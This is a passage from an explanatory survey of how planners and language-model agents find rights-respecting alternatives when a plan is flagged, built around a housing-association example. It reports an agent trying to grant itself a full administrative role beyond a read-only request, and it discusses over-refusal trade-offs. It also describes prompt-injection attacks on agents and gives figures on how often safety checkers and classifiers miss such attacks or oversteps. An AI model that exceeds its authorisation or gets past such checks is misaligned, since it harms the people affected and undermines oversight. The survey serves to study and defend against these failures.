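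A test that looks only at a plan's final state lets the housing agent read the medical records as long as it deletes its copies afterwards. A restore condition on "the association does not hold the records" has the same loophole. A dont-disturb condition closes this loophole because the plan violates the condition as soon as the agent obtains the records. Restore conditions suit claims that a person can get back in full, such as the use of a meeting room.

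Dont-disturb conditions resemble negative rights in that they forbid the agent from adding violations but don't require it to correct those that existed before it started. They can't conflict with one another, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Each condition applies to every person separately, so the agent may not expose one applicant's illness to protect two others.

Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each condition. If an effect conflicts with a condition, the planner has four possible repairs. For example, opening an applicant's record could conflict with the condition "either the association does not know of the applicant's illness, or she has agreed to let it know".

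- *Disavow*: keep the action if its bad effect was already true at the start. The applicant may have told the association about her illness herself.
- *Confront*: if the bad effect occurs only under some condition, make sure that condition is false. Opening the file reveals an illness only if the file contains health information, so the clinic could remove those pages first.
- *Evade*: make another part of the rule true. The agent could obtain her agreement before opening the record.
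- *Refuse*: leave the action out and look for another that does the same job, such as ranking by declared need.

Here "refuse" means rejecting one step. The agent refuses the whole task only when the planner can't find an acceptable plan. Weld and Etzioni's planner stops at the first plan that meets the goal and the conditions, so its search order may determine whether the housing agent asks for consent or switches to declared need. The planner also can't check whether an applicant agreed freely unless the model represents that.

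Each comparison takes little computation, since its running time is proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the condition. The effect on the search as a whole is harder to predict. Ruling actions out leaves fewer plans to consider, but the planner may have to search much deeper to find a safe one, or may never stop. For restore conditions, the planner first reaches the goal and then adds steps to undo the changes it made. This works well when most actions are reversible. It can fail when the planner reaches the goal by causing irreversible changes that another plan would have avoided, because it doesn't go back to reconsider how it reached the goal.

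### Plans that leave other people's options open

Weld and Etzioni's method requires someone to write down each condition in advance. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, starts instead from what other people or machines might want to do next. A plan has a *goal side effect* on someone if it leaves them unable to reach a goal they could have reached before. It has a *policy side effect* if their existing way of reaching the goal no longer works, even if another way does.

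In the paper's example, a truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain, but neither can cross oil. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that cleans the right ones blocks only one goal. The raccoon can then still reach the fountain, though not by its original path.

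To find such a plan, Klassen and colleagues add steps to the planning problem. Once the truck has reached the factory, the planner must go through a list of goals that the others might have. For each goal, it can either find a way for the other agent to reach it, which adds no penalty, or skip it and take a penalty. The plan with the lowest total penalty is the one that blocks least. Because the planner minimises a total, it could block one person's goal to keep two others open. A designer who wanted to protect a particular goal as a right could remove the option to skip it, and the planner would then have to keep that goal reachable or report that it had no plan.

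In 11 of the 12 problems that Klassen and colleagues tested, the plans that minimised goal side effects blocked no goals. In the truck problem, they blocked one. Finding these plans took between 14 and 97 seconds, compared with half a second or less for ordinary planning. Preparing the problem can also be slow. In one case, adding irrelevant objects until there were three times as many raised the preparation time from 0.9 to 48.5 seconds. The method therefore suits tasks that the agent plans in advance, with a short list of people and goals to protect.

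They also tried changing as little as possible. In one problem, this cut the number of changed facts that the goal didn't require from six to two. But the resulting plan blocked someone's goal that the ordinary plan had left open, so a plan that changes less can still be worse for someone it affects.

A plan can also block someone's goal without violating their rights. When the housing association lets its 12 flats, 188 other applicants can no longer get one, but that alone doesn't wrong any of them. The planner would also not detect a secret reading of an applicant's records unless someone had listed "keep my illness from the association" among her goals. Hooker and Kim's principle of autonomy has a similar gap. Side effects are probably most useful for finding people the flag did not mention but the new plan would affect.

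### When no plan complies

A planner with hard constraints may find no plan. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, consider emergencies in which an agent may have to break a rule to reach an important goal. Their system assigns penalty points to rules and uses them to rank plans that break rules. For emergencies, an earlier system by Harders and Inclezan had a "risky" mode, which ignored the rules and looked only for the shortest plan.

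Their example is a self-driving car with a scale of one to three points for each violation. Three of its possible plans have four steps each, so the risky mode treats them as equally good:

1. The car drives on while pedestrians are crossing (3 points), and may later run a red light (3 more).
2. It enters a street marked "Do not enter" (3 points), then drives at 65 mph where the limit is 45 (3 points).
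3. It takes the same route as in the second plan but keeps to 45 mph (3 points in total).

By these penalties, the third plan is better than the second. But if the traffic light is green, the first plan also scores 3, so driving at pedestrians counts as no worse than using the wrong street. Tummala and Inclezan recognise that the three-point scale has problems, and they refine the penalty for failing to stop for pedestrians.

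Adding up points treats rights as something to weigh against other considerations, which a side constraint does not allow. A designer can limit this by having the planner first search only for plans without violations, and rank plans with violations only if it finds none. The least bad plan may still violate someone's right. Because the system records which rules each plan breaks, its ranking would help whoever has the authority to decide whether an emergency justifies breaking one.

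### Trying out a person's suggestion

People reviewing a plan may suggest alternatives of their own. Krarup and colleagues' system turns a user's suggested change into a constraint on the planning model, plans again, and compares the new plan with the old one. For example, a caseworker might ask why the housing agent doesn't use the declared-need forms. The constraint would require the plan to use the forms without opening the medical records, and the comparison would show whether the agent could still fill all 12 flats by the deadline and whether the new plan was permissible.

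Because the planner rebuilds everything that depends on the changed step, this method avoids the gaps that a local swap can leave. The planner has to solve a new problem for every suggestion, which is reasonable when a person will spend several minutes reading the answer. The method suits cases in which someone has a specific alternative in mind but can't tell what else would have to change.

### What the guarantees depend on

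A safety proof shows only that an alternative follows the written rule in the modelled world. Krasowski and colleagues' guarantee needs a model that covers everything the real system might do that affects safety, and observations of the current state that are accurate within known limits. Weld and Etzioni assume more: that the agent knows the initial state completely and correctly, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. Those assumptions don't hold in a housing office, where applicants can withdraw consent while the agent is working and colleagues can edit the same files.

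The model also needs facts detailed enough to represent the harm. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, a planner can't avoid breaking a vase if its model doesn't represent whether the vase is broken. Suppose the housing agent uses the "confront" repair, and the clinic removes the pages marked as health information before the agent opens the file. In the model, the file no longer reveals any illness, and the plan satisfies the dont-disturb condition at every step. But if the remaining pages include a request for parking near the dialysis unit three times a week, the association still learns of the applicant's illness.

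## Generating alternatives with language-model agents

A planner can combine only actions that someone has described to it in advance, whereas an agent built on a language model can propose anything it can put into words or code. The agent can therefore look for alternatives in a setting as open-ended as a housing office. However, there is no proof that the alternative is safe. The checker is usually another language model, which sometimes misjudges a proposal.

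### The loop, step by step

Many of these agents follow a cycle called ReAct. The agent writes a sentence or two about what it will do next, issues a *tool call* (a structured command to another program, such as a database query), reads the result and starts again. The checker comes in after the agent issues the tool call and before the tool runs. At each step, TRIAD, the system that Sun and colleagues built, works like this:

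1. The agent proposes a plan and a tool call.
2. The checker reads the user's task, the steps already carried out, the list of tools and the new proposal. It then writes feedback and gives a verdict.
3. If the verdict is "proceed", the tool runs and the agent moves on to its next step.
4. If the verdict is "refuse", the agent writes a refusal and the task ends.
5. If the verdict is "update", the agent receives the feedback and writes a new proposal, which goes back to the checker.
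6. After three "update" verdicts at the same step, the task ends without running the tool.

In the housing case, the agent might first propose querying the applicants' medical records. The checker returns "update" because the applicants have not agreed to this. The agent then proposes looking at pharmacy payments, and the checker responds that these would also reveal illnesses. Its third proposal is to use the declared-need forms, and the checker lets it proceed. If the checker had not detected what pharmacy payments reveal, the search would have stopped at the second proposal.

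Long searches were rare in Sun and colleagues' tests. The checker requested an update 1,885 times. It reached "proceed" or "refuse" after one revision in 93.4% of these cases and after two in 4.1%. The other 2.5% reached the limit.

TRIAD doesn't add rejected proposals to the history that the checker reads, so the checker judges each new proposal independently of the rejected ones. This keeps earlier rejections from counting against a good alternative, but it can hide a pattern, such as three attempts in a row to find out about the same person's health.

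### Training a checker to ask for revisions

Sun and colleagues trained their checker on a dataset they built from 5,288 trajectories, which are records of what an agent did on a task. They took the tasks from four existing safety benchmarks, used GPT-5.4 to rewrite them as longer jobs, and had agents attempt them. They then labelled each trajectory:

- "proceed" if the agent kept to a legitimate task;
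- "update" if the task was legitimate but the agent followed an instruction that an attacker had planted;
- "refuse" if the user's request was itself harmful.

GPT-5.4 also wrote feedback on each trajectory, covering what the user wanted, what the agent was about to do, whether the two matched and what the security risks were. Sun and colleagues discarded any feedback whose verdict contradicted the label, and trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the rest.

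These labels limit what the checker can learn about rights. In every "update" example, an outsider's instruction had misled the agent. None resembles the housing plan, where the agent itself chose a method that infringes the applicants' claims.

Agent Security Bench, one of the two benchmarks Sun and colleagues used, pairs 51 legitimate tasks with 40 attacker instructions. They placed the attack either in the user's request or in a tool's output. The table averages the results over both placements and four agents.

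| Checker | Attack succeeded | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.45% | 28.45% | 5.29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 5.48% | 26.42% | 56.93% |
| TS-Guard, an earlier checker | 7.53% | 15.72% | 62.67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 10.42% | 68.60% | 20.41% |

Training the checker raised task completion by 42 percentage points but also raised attack success by five points. The untrained checker stopped more attacks, but mostly by making the agent give up.

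Two features of the benchmark make these results look better than they would for a rights violation. The planted instructions told the agent not to use any other tools, which helps explain why unprotected agents completed so few tasks. The benchmark also fixes the correct solution in advance, typically as two or more particular tools used in the right order, so an agent can succeed by returning to what it would have done without the attack.

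The scoring is suitably strict because it counts an attack as successful as soon as the agent uses the attacker's tool, even if the agent later changes course. The same standard would suit scoring whether an agent reads medical records.

The other benchmark, AgentHarm, tests agents on both harmful and harmless requests. Sun and colleagues combine an agent's score for harmless work, B, with its score for harmful work, H, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

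2B(1 − H) / (B + 1 − H)

On average, TRIAD raised this combined score from 62.42% to 80.92%, but GPT-5.1's score fell slightly, from 80.31% to 79.73%. Its harmful-work score fell from 21.71% to 13.66%, and the formula implies that its harmless-work score also fell, from about 82% to 74%. An agent that already refuses most harmful requests may gain little from the checker.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that each check and revision adds delay, that a larger model and more training data might give more stable verdicts, and that they tested only certain kinds of attack. When there was no attack, agents with the trained checker completed nearly as many tasks as agents without one.

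### How much the feedback matters

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced TS-Guard, the earlier checker in the table. TS-Guard writes a short analysis of each tool call, judges whether the user's request is harmful and whether the call is connected to an attack, and rates the call as safe, controversial or unsafe. Agents in the TRIAD loop completed far fewer tasks with TS-Guard than with Sun and colleagues' checker. But the two checkers differ in both their verdicts and their feedback, so this comparison can't show how much the feedback contributed.

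In a better test of this, Mou and colleagues kept the checker and the Qwen2.5-14B agent the same and changed only how much of the checker's output the agent received. The attacks came through tool outputs.

| What the agent received | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no checker) | 86.50% | 52.25% |
| The safety rating only | 26.04% | 52.45% |
| The rating, analysis and other judgements | 7.00% | 58.12% |

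The rating alone prevented most of the attacks, but it hardly helped the agent complete its task. The full feedback reduced attack success by another 19 percentage points and raised task completion by nearly six. This supports giving reasons with a flag, though only one agent was tested, and the feedback explained attacks rather than rights violations.

Mou and colleagues also compared their loop with LlamaFirewall, a system that ends the task when it detects an attack. Both used TS-Guard to protect an agent built on GPT-4o. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the agent completed 20.79% of tasks with LlamaFirewall and 42.78% with the loop. Attack success rates were almost the same, at 0.95% with LlamaFirewall and 1.16% with the loop. An extra input filter in LlamaFirewall may explain some of the difference in completed tasks, but most of it probably comes from letting the agent try again.

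Trying again helps only if the checker can recognise a good alternative. On AgentDojo trajectories, GPT-4o caught every unsafe step but judged only 55.74% of all steps correctly, because it flagged so many harmless ones. Mou and colleagues found that several checkers flagged harmless steps simply because there had been an attack earlier in the history. Such a checker would reject the corrected plan along with the original. Another checker, TS-Guard, judged 91.72% of the steps correctly and caught 89.49% of the unsafe ones.

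Feedback may also widen the agent's search. Mou and colleagues measured the entropy of the agent's output, which is higher when the model spreads probability more evenly over possible next words. Without a checker, entropy fell as the agent worked, but with feedback it rose at the risky steps. They interpret this rise as the agent exploring safer options. But higher entropy shows only that probability is less concentrated on one continuation, and the other continuations may be no better.

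Each team found that its own system worked best. When tool outputs contained attacks, agents using Mou and colleagues' loop completed about half or more of their tasks in that team's tests, but only 10% to 16% in Sun and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark. The two teams used different agents, and Sun and colleagues changed some of the benchmark's settings, so a third group would need to test both systems under the same conditions to find out which works better.

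Mou and colleagues note that agents sometimes fail to take even good feedback into account, and that training the agent and checker separately can leave them in conflict.

### Rewriting the whole plan

A separate model can also rewrite the plan. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) include an optional "revision agent" in EVOLVE, the system they present in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*. EVOLVE writes small programs that detect particular risks, checks them for security flaws and keeps the ones that pass for later use. If EVOLVE flags a plan as unsafe, the revision agent receives the user's request, the planned actions and a description of the risk, and writes a new sequence of actions.

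In the most convincing demonstration, a robot arm has to move a knife along a path with a cube in the way. The revised plan moves the cube first and then the knife. Weld and Etzioni call this repair "confront", which keeps the action and removes the condition that makes it harmful.

Another example is much weaker. A user asks a household robot to heat a phone in a microwave, and the revision agent has it put the phone on a table instead. This alternative is safe but does not serve the stated goal of heating the phone, although Yang and colleagues say that it preserves the user's core intent. The revision agent's instructions also contain almost the same example, with an electronic device in place of the phone. The demonstration therefore provides little evidence that the system can find alternatives by itself.

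Unlike TRIAD, EVOLVE's published algorithm returns the new plan without checking it again. Yang and colleagues report benchmark scores for how well the system distinguishes safe from unsafe behaviour; for the revision agent, they give illustrative cases but no success rate.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode uses the loop in everyday work. Its limit is three denials in a row or 20 in a session, while TRIAD allows three updates per step. Anthropic describes auto mode's limit as a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

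The classifier has more than 20 default rules about what to block, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. It also treats anything the agent chose to do by itself as unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise. In one case inside the company, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked this because the role went far beyond the request and a read-only role was an obvious alternative.

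#### Error rates

The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast, gives a yes or no, and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same information before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on real tool calls by its employees, real cases of an agent overstepping what the user had authorised, and artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real oversteps | Misses, 1,000 artificial leaks |
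|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but more than doubles the miss rate. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for someone writing software, but if a miss would wrong a third party, a designer might prefer the stricter first stage, since a false alarm only makes the agent retry. However, the first stage's false-alarm rate is 8.5%, so false alarms alone would reach the limit of 20 denials after about 235 permissible actions, and a person would have to step in fairly often.

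The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine misses in 52 cases. If those cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. But they weren't random, since employees or later reviews had singled them out. Even a 9% miss rate matters when an agent can make several attempts.

Most of the misses Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent, which is a serious weakness for a rights checker. The classifier read too much into vague requests and sometimes took approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

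#### What the classifier can see

Anthropic hides the results of tool calls from the classifier, as well as the agent's explanations, because an attacker might have planted instructions in the results. In its tests, the classifier missed more oversteps when it saw the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic therefore shows it the user's messages and the tool calls.

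This works less well when the relevant consent comes from someone other than the user. If the housing applicants returned signed consent forms by email, the agent would read them through a tool, but the classifier wouldn't receive them and would have only the association's word that the applicants had agreed. The system could look up each applicant's consent in a trusted register and give the result directly to the classifier. Anthropic already does something similar for code, by giving the classifier information about whether an upload's destination is public or private.

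In the housing case, the violation is reading the medical records. The classifier doesn't review read-only commands, so it wouldn't check that step if the records were ordinary files that the agent could open. This design suits the classifier's purpose of preventing damage and unauthorised actions, but a system that protects privacy would also have to check reads.

#### The current state

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Anthropic has also added "hard denies", actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, and organisations can add their own. Hard denies would suit rights that the user cannot waive, such as the applicants' claims in the housing case.

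Before the change, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment, and replaced one of the approval requests they saw with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This raises doubts about bringing in a person when the agent runs out of attempts. The person may do better than the testers, because a series of denials is an obvious warning and such requests should be rarer. The type of request may also matter. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude presents. An agent that has reached its limit might therefore do better to present a complete alternative plan than to ask permission for one more command.

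Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the classifier with artificial attacks. After Anthropic made improvements, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate for ordinary use. The work with Apollo and the study of testers both appear in Anthropic's own announcement of a product change.

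Some customers still keep a person involved when an action affects other people. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed users at three companies for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. One engineer reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they are sent. A manager at another company set auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people. At the third company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial.

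Anthropic says that Claude "usually" finds another way after a denial. It gives no figure for how often this happens, or how often the alternative both completes the user's task and is acceptable to everyone it affects.

### Training the habit in advance

Developers can also train a model to offer an acceptable alternative in its first response. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that judges the model's answer, whereas older training judged whether the user's request was harmful. The method is useful for requests that could serve a good or bad purpose. For example, a model might explain in general terms how a type of lock works and direct the user to a locksmith, without giving instructions for opening it.

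The model first learns to reason about written safety policies. It then goes through reinforcement learning, with a reward for being helpful and a penalty for unsafe answers that grows with their severity. The reward covers indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to achieve the user's aim, so an answer that offers this help can earn more reward than a refusal alone. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, which it trained this way, was safer than its earlier model o3 on requests with both good and bad uses, made less severe mistakes, and was substantially more helpful.

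A penalty that grows with severity is a sensible way to teach a model to avoid the worst answers. But it doesn't turn a right into a side constraint, because a large enough reward for helpfulness could outweigh a small penalty. An agent trained this way would still need a separate check for any actions it must never take.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious and doesn't change what the model will and won't do. When the model refuses, the method steers its answer towards an explanation and a constructive alternative. In the housing case, the agent would still refuse to read the records but also suggest using the declared-need forms.

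These methods train or steer models using safety policies. Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran (2026), who work at Google, ask in *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* whether the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could serve as a training target. They gave two models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini, 100 simulated cases in which an agent had failed. The models assessed each failure and suggested how to resolve it, using either a set of human rights principles or a list of AI risks from government and company policies. The experiment tested whether human rights principles would produce different feedback. A developer could later use that feedback to train an agent, but the researchers didn't train one in this experiment.

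In one case, an agent searches for earlier inventions that resemble a new surgical suture. It misses one in a Japanese manual and wrongly concludes that the suture can be patented. Feedback based on the list of AI risks recommends adding disclaimers and consulting a patent attorney. Feedback based on human rights warns that a patent could restrict access to medical care, and suggests consulting medical and legal experts and considering licences that would keep the suture affordable in poorer regions.

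The second response considers people outside the conversation, as a rights checker must. But it doesn't work as an alternative if the earlier invention means that the suture can't be patented, because there would be no patent to license. The agent first needs to search more thoroughly, and neither piece of advice, as Vazquez Llorente and colleagues describe it, includes that step. The right to health is also largely a positive right, which Bajgar and Horenovsky would leave out of their minimum. Using the whole Declaration as a target would therefore require much more of an agent than not interfering with people.

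Vazquez Llorente and colleagues also had the models consider how vulnerable the affected people were and whether the harm could be undone. Both questions would be useful in the housing case. Many of the applicants are in a weak position. The association can correct a ranking before it lets the flats, but it can't make its staff forget who is ill.

The article gives no figures for how often the rights-based feedback was better. It also acknowledges that rights can conflict, and calls for rules that direct agents to sources such as court decisions so that agents don't settle these conflicts on their own.

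### Security tests and rights tests

Most of the language-model agent tests described here measure security or unauthorised action, and few measure rights violations. TRIAD and ToolSafe count successful attacks and harmful requests the agent carries out. Anthropic counts dangerous commands and actions that go beyond what the user authorised. These can overlap with rights violations, as when an attacker steals someone's medical records. But the housing association could wrong all 200 applicants by authorising its agent to read their medical records, even with no attacker involved.

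*UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models handle human rights, provides evidence that measures of safety and fairness don't track compliance with legal rights, and that the most consequential failures pass ordinary safety filters. The paper therefore recommends testing those filters against rights as well as measures such as toxicity.

It also identifies a risk in training models on human feedback, which tends to reward balanced answers that consider trade-offs. International law allows no balancing for some rights, such as those against slavery and torture. A model trained to compromise might respond to a flag by proposing a milder form of the same violation. If a plan to torture a prisoner for information were flagged, for instance, a less painful form of torture would not be an acceptable alternative.

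*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can recognise violations in realistic situations and connect them to the relevant human rights law. A checker needs this ability to explain which right a plan infringes, but finding an alternative requires more than recognising the violation.

A test for the housing case would begin with a plan in which the agent's own method infringes a right, and let the agent revise the plan after it is flagged. It would score whether the agent filled the 12 flats separately from whether the association learned of anyone's illness without permission. Agent Security Bench already separates task completion from attack success, so researchers could adapt its scoring. They would also need to accept more than one correct solution, since either asking for consent or using declared need could be a good answer, depending on the applicant.

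## Choosing between alternatives when each costs something

An alternative that respects everyone's rights may achieve less than the flagged plan. In the housing case, some applicants won't return a consent form before the end of the month, and others won't have declared everything they need. Someone then has to decide how much of the goal to give up and who should bear the loss.

### The price of compliance

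The *price of compliance* is how much of the goal an agent loses by respecting a right. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, call it the "price of morality". They define it for an agent that follows a policy, which gives an action for every state the agent might be in. Let V*(s) be the total reward the agent can expect from state s under the best policy of all, and Vρ(s) the total under the best policy that obeys the moral rules ρ. The price is

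ψ = max over all s of |Vρ(s) − V*(s)|

The formula uses the state where compliance causes the largest loss, so it can overstate the loss for an agent that rarely reaches that state. *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, gives an early example in which a robot has to cross a library without being too loud or too close to anyone. The robot takes a longer path, for a loss of 15.2%.

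Svegliato and colleagues later simulated a car that could drive at the speed limit, 10 mph below it or 10 mph above it. Travel time determined the reward. The table shows the value lost to the restrictions on three trips, as a share of the value of the best unrestricted policy.

| Rules | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful driving is a duty, but the car may neglect it up to a generous limit | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
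| Never exceed the speed limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Also stay below the limit when there are many pedestrians | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Also avoid highways, the school and the college | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The same rules can delay one trip slightly and another by a lot, so a single average would be of little use to a developer. The delays are also measured against an unrestricted car that drove above the speed limit, so part of each delay is time that the car could save only by speeding.

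Sometimes the rules and the task are incompatible. Svegliato and colleagues call a system "unrealizable" if no policy satisfies its moral rules. They advise its developers to reconsider the moral implications, and then perhaps to extend the agent's model or adjust the rules if that is safe. But a policy of doing nothing may satisfy the rules without completing the task. The housing agent can always choose option D, so it counts as realizable even if it can't fill any flats. A rights check would be more useful if it tested whether any compliant policy reaches an acceptable minimum, such as filling eight flats.

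### The housing figures

The table uses invented figures for the flagged plan and the four options.

| Option | Flats filled on time | People whose health the association examines without consent | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged plan: read the medical records | 12 | 200 | All 200 applicants |
| A: ask for consent | 10 | 0 | Applicants who don't answer, and two households that wait longer |
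| B: use declared need | 9 | 0 | Applicants with undeclared needs, and three households that wait longer |
| C: infer illness from pharmacy payments | 12 | 200 | All 200 applicants |
| D: stop and hand over to a person | 0 | 0 | Twelve households that wait longer |

The best compliant option is A, which gives 10 flats instead of 12, a loss of about 17%. If the applicants don't consent freely, A is no longer compliant and the loss rises to three flats, or 25%. Lenders can measure comparable trade-offs on past loans, but the association would have to estimate these figures before it acts.

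One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. On the two numerical measures, A dominates B and D, because none of the three examines anyone's health without consent and A fills the most flats. Nothing dominates the flagged plan or C, because they are the only options that fill 12 flats. A planner that discards dominated options would therefore discard B and keep two options that violate someone's rights.

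Whether A dominates B also depends on which losses the association counts. An applicant who is in hospital when the consent form arrives may lose her chance under A, whereas B uses a form she has already submitted. If the association counts such people separately, A no longer dominates B. But B is worse for someone who was too embarrassed to declare a disability. The association can't use the total number of flats to decide which of these two people should bear the risk.

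### Rights as hard constraints

A system that treats rights as hard constraints rules out the flagged plan and C, then chooses A because it fills the most flats of the remaining options. Nobody has to decide how many flats an applicant's privacy is worth. The system would refuse to read the records even if doing so filled 1,000 more flats.

Constraints may also be easier to write correctly. Svegliato and colleagues asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make a simulated car obey a set of moral requirements. The car could break the ordinary speed rules at most once per trip on average, and could never speed among heavy pedestrian traffic. Each expert did the task twice, in random order, once by changing the car's rewards and once by writing a separate moral constraint. Every constraint produced the fastest policy that met the requirements. Most of the changed rewards made the car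 either break the rules too often or drive more slowly than necessary. Writing the constraint took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for changing the rewards.

Seven people is a small sample, and the requirements suited the constraint, which has a setting for how much neglect of duty to tolerate. With this setting, a mathematical constraint can be weaker than a right, because a limit of one expected violation per trip still allows violations.

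Hard constraints are least convincing when a small infringement would prevent something terrible. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives such a case in *Rights and Agency* (1982). Donna learns that a gang plans to beat up her friend Ali. To find out where he is and warn him, she would have to break into another man's room. If that man's rights are absolute constraints, she must let the gang beat Ali up. Most people would think she should break in and apologise afterwards.

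### Rights in strict order

A system can instead rank its values and use a lower one only when options tie on all the higher ones. If "examine nobody's health without consent" comes first and "fill the flats" second, then A, B and D tie on the first value and A does best on the second. A hard constraint would give the same result here. The two approaches differ when every option infringes a right, because the system can still use the ranking to find the option that infringes least.

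*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) illustrates such a ranking of values with a robot that delivers blood in a hospital. When someone blocks its way, the robot can ask the person to move, then wait, or it can sound a loud air horn. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. If prompt delivery comes third, the robot asks and waits. For an urgent operation, the hospital can rank prompt delivery second, above not annoying anyone, and the robot then uses the horn. Near an operating theatre the horn is dangerous, so the robot waits even if the delivery is urgent.

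Grandi and colleagues recommend never letting delivery rank above safety. They also point out that a strict order is easy to explain, because a single value or set of values always decides between two plans. An applicant who asks why the association didn't use the quicker method can therefore get a short, truthful answer.

Ranking values in a strict order gives bad answers when a tiny gain on a higher value requires a large loss on a lower one. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and will probably die before his next delivery. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to enter her house and take it, and losing it would put her at some risk. When the planner put Carla's welfare first, Hal had to stay at home, because any risk to her was too much. When it put Hal's welfare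 first, any chance of saving him justified risking her life.

Some systems approximate a strict order with very unequal weights. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, test learning agents on 98 variations of the trolley problem. In one of them, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and one dies if it pushes him onto the track. The agent gets a score from 0 to 1 on each norm, where 1 is perfect. Each norm's weight is

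(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference in score that matters. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. With β = 0.01, a norm just above it has a weight of (1 + 1)/0.01 = 200, and a third norm above both would have a weight of 20,200.

Suppose the higher norm forbids causing harm by pushing someone, and the lower one is to minimise deaths. Pulling the lever gets the best total score, about 0.997 out of 1. Doing nothing leads to two more deaths but still scores 0.995. A high total can hide a serious failure on a lower norm, so anyone using such a scale should also check the score for each norm.

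Rosen and colleagues' training results complicate the case for hard constraints. They compared several ways to train an agent, including two that try to keep the expected moral cost below a limit. A method that subtracted a weighted moral cost from the reward scored highest in all 14 combinations of dilemma and ranking they report. Svegliato and colleagues' constraints worked well on a problem that a solver could solve exactly. An agent that learns by trial and error may need penalties during training even if a separate check enforces the constraint afterwards.

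### Rights weighed against benefits

The third approach maximises G − λV, which here is the number of flats filled minus λ flats for each person whose rights the association violates. The flagged plan scores 12 − 200λ and A scores 10, so the agent chooses A only if λ is more than 0.01, or one flat per 100 people.

The weight λ must be larger when there are fewer victims. Suppose the agent could fill all 12 flats by secretly reading just one applicant's record. That plan would score 12 − λ, so λ would have to be more than 2 to protect her. A weight large enough to protect 200 people together may therefore be too small to protect one. If the secret reading helped fill 1,000 more flats, no weight below 1,000 would protect her. Kolker and colleagues make a similar point about adding up harms. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which many people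 would reject.

Weighing does handle risk and degree well. It allows a 1% chance that a consent form is invalid to be treated differently from a 50% chance, whereas a strict order that puts consent first requires accepting any loss of flats to avoid the 1% risk. Sen's version also meets the objection that weighing treats a rights violation as just another drawback. He proposes counting the fulfilment of rights among the goals themselves, so preventing a violation is a reason to act. On this view, Donna may break into the room because the beating would violate Ali's rights more seriously than her entry would violate the other man's.

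Sen's proposal conflicts with Nozick's side constraints. Those constraints seem too strict for Donna, who knows about the gang and needs to break only one door. They are more attractive for a software agent that acts on thousands of uncertain predictions. If the agent read private messages whenever it expected to prevent a worse violation, it would wrong many people through false alarms alone.

These approaches can work together. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) proposes that law and safety set fixed limits, and that the system negotiate the remaining trade-offs among the people it affects. For example, a drone that monitors the environment must follow aviation rules, but it can adjust how closely it films according to what local people and conservationists want. The proposal is a research agenda, and its weakness from the standpoint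 of rights is that it treats local people's privacy mostly as negotiable, though some filming may infringe claims that a majority of them can't waive.

The division suits the housing case better. The rule against examining people's health without consent would be a fixed limit. Applicants could then help choose between A and B, since they know how many people would miss a form and how many have failed to declare something.

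### The legal test of necessity

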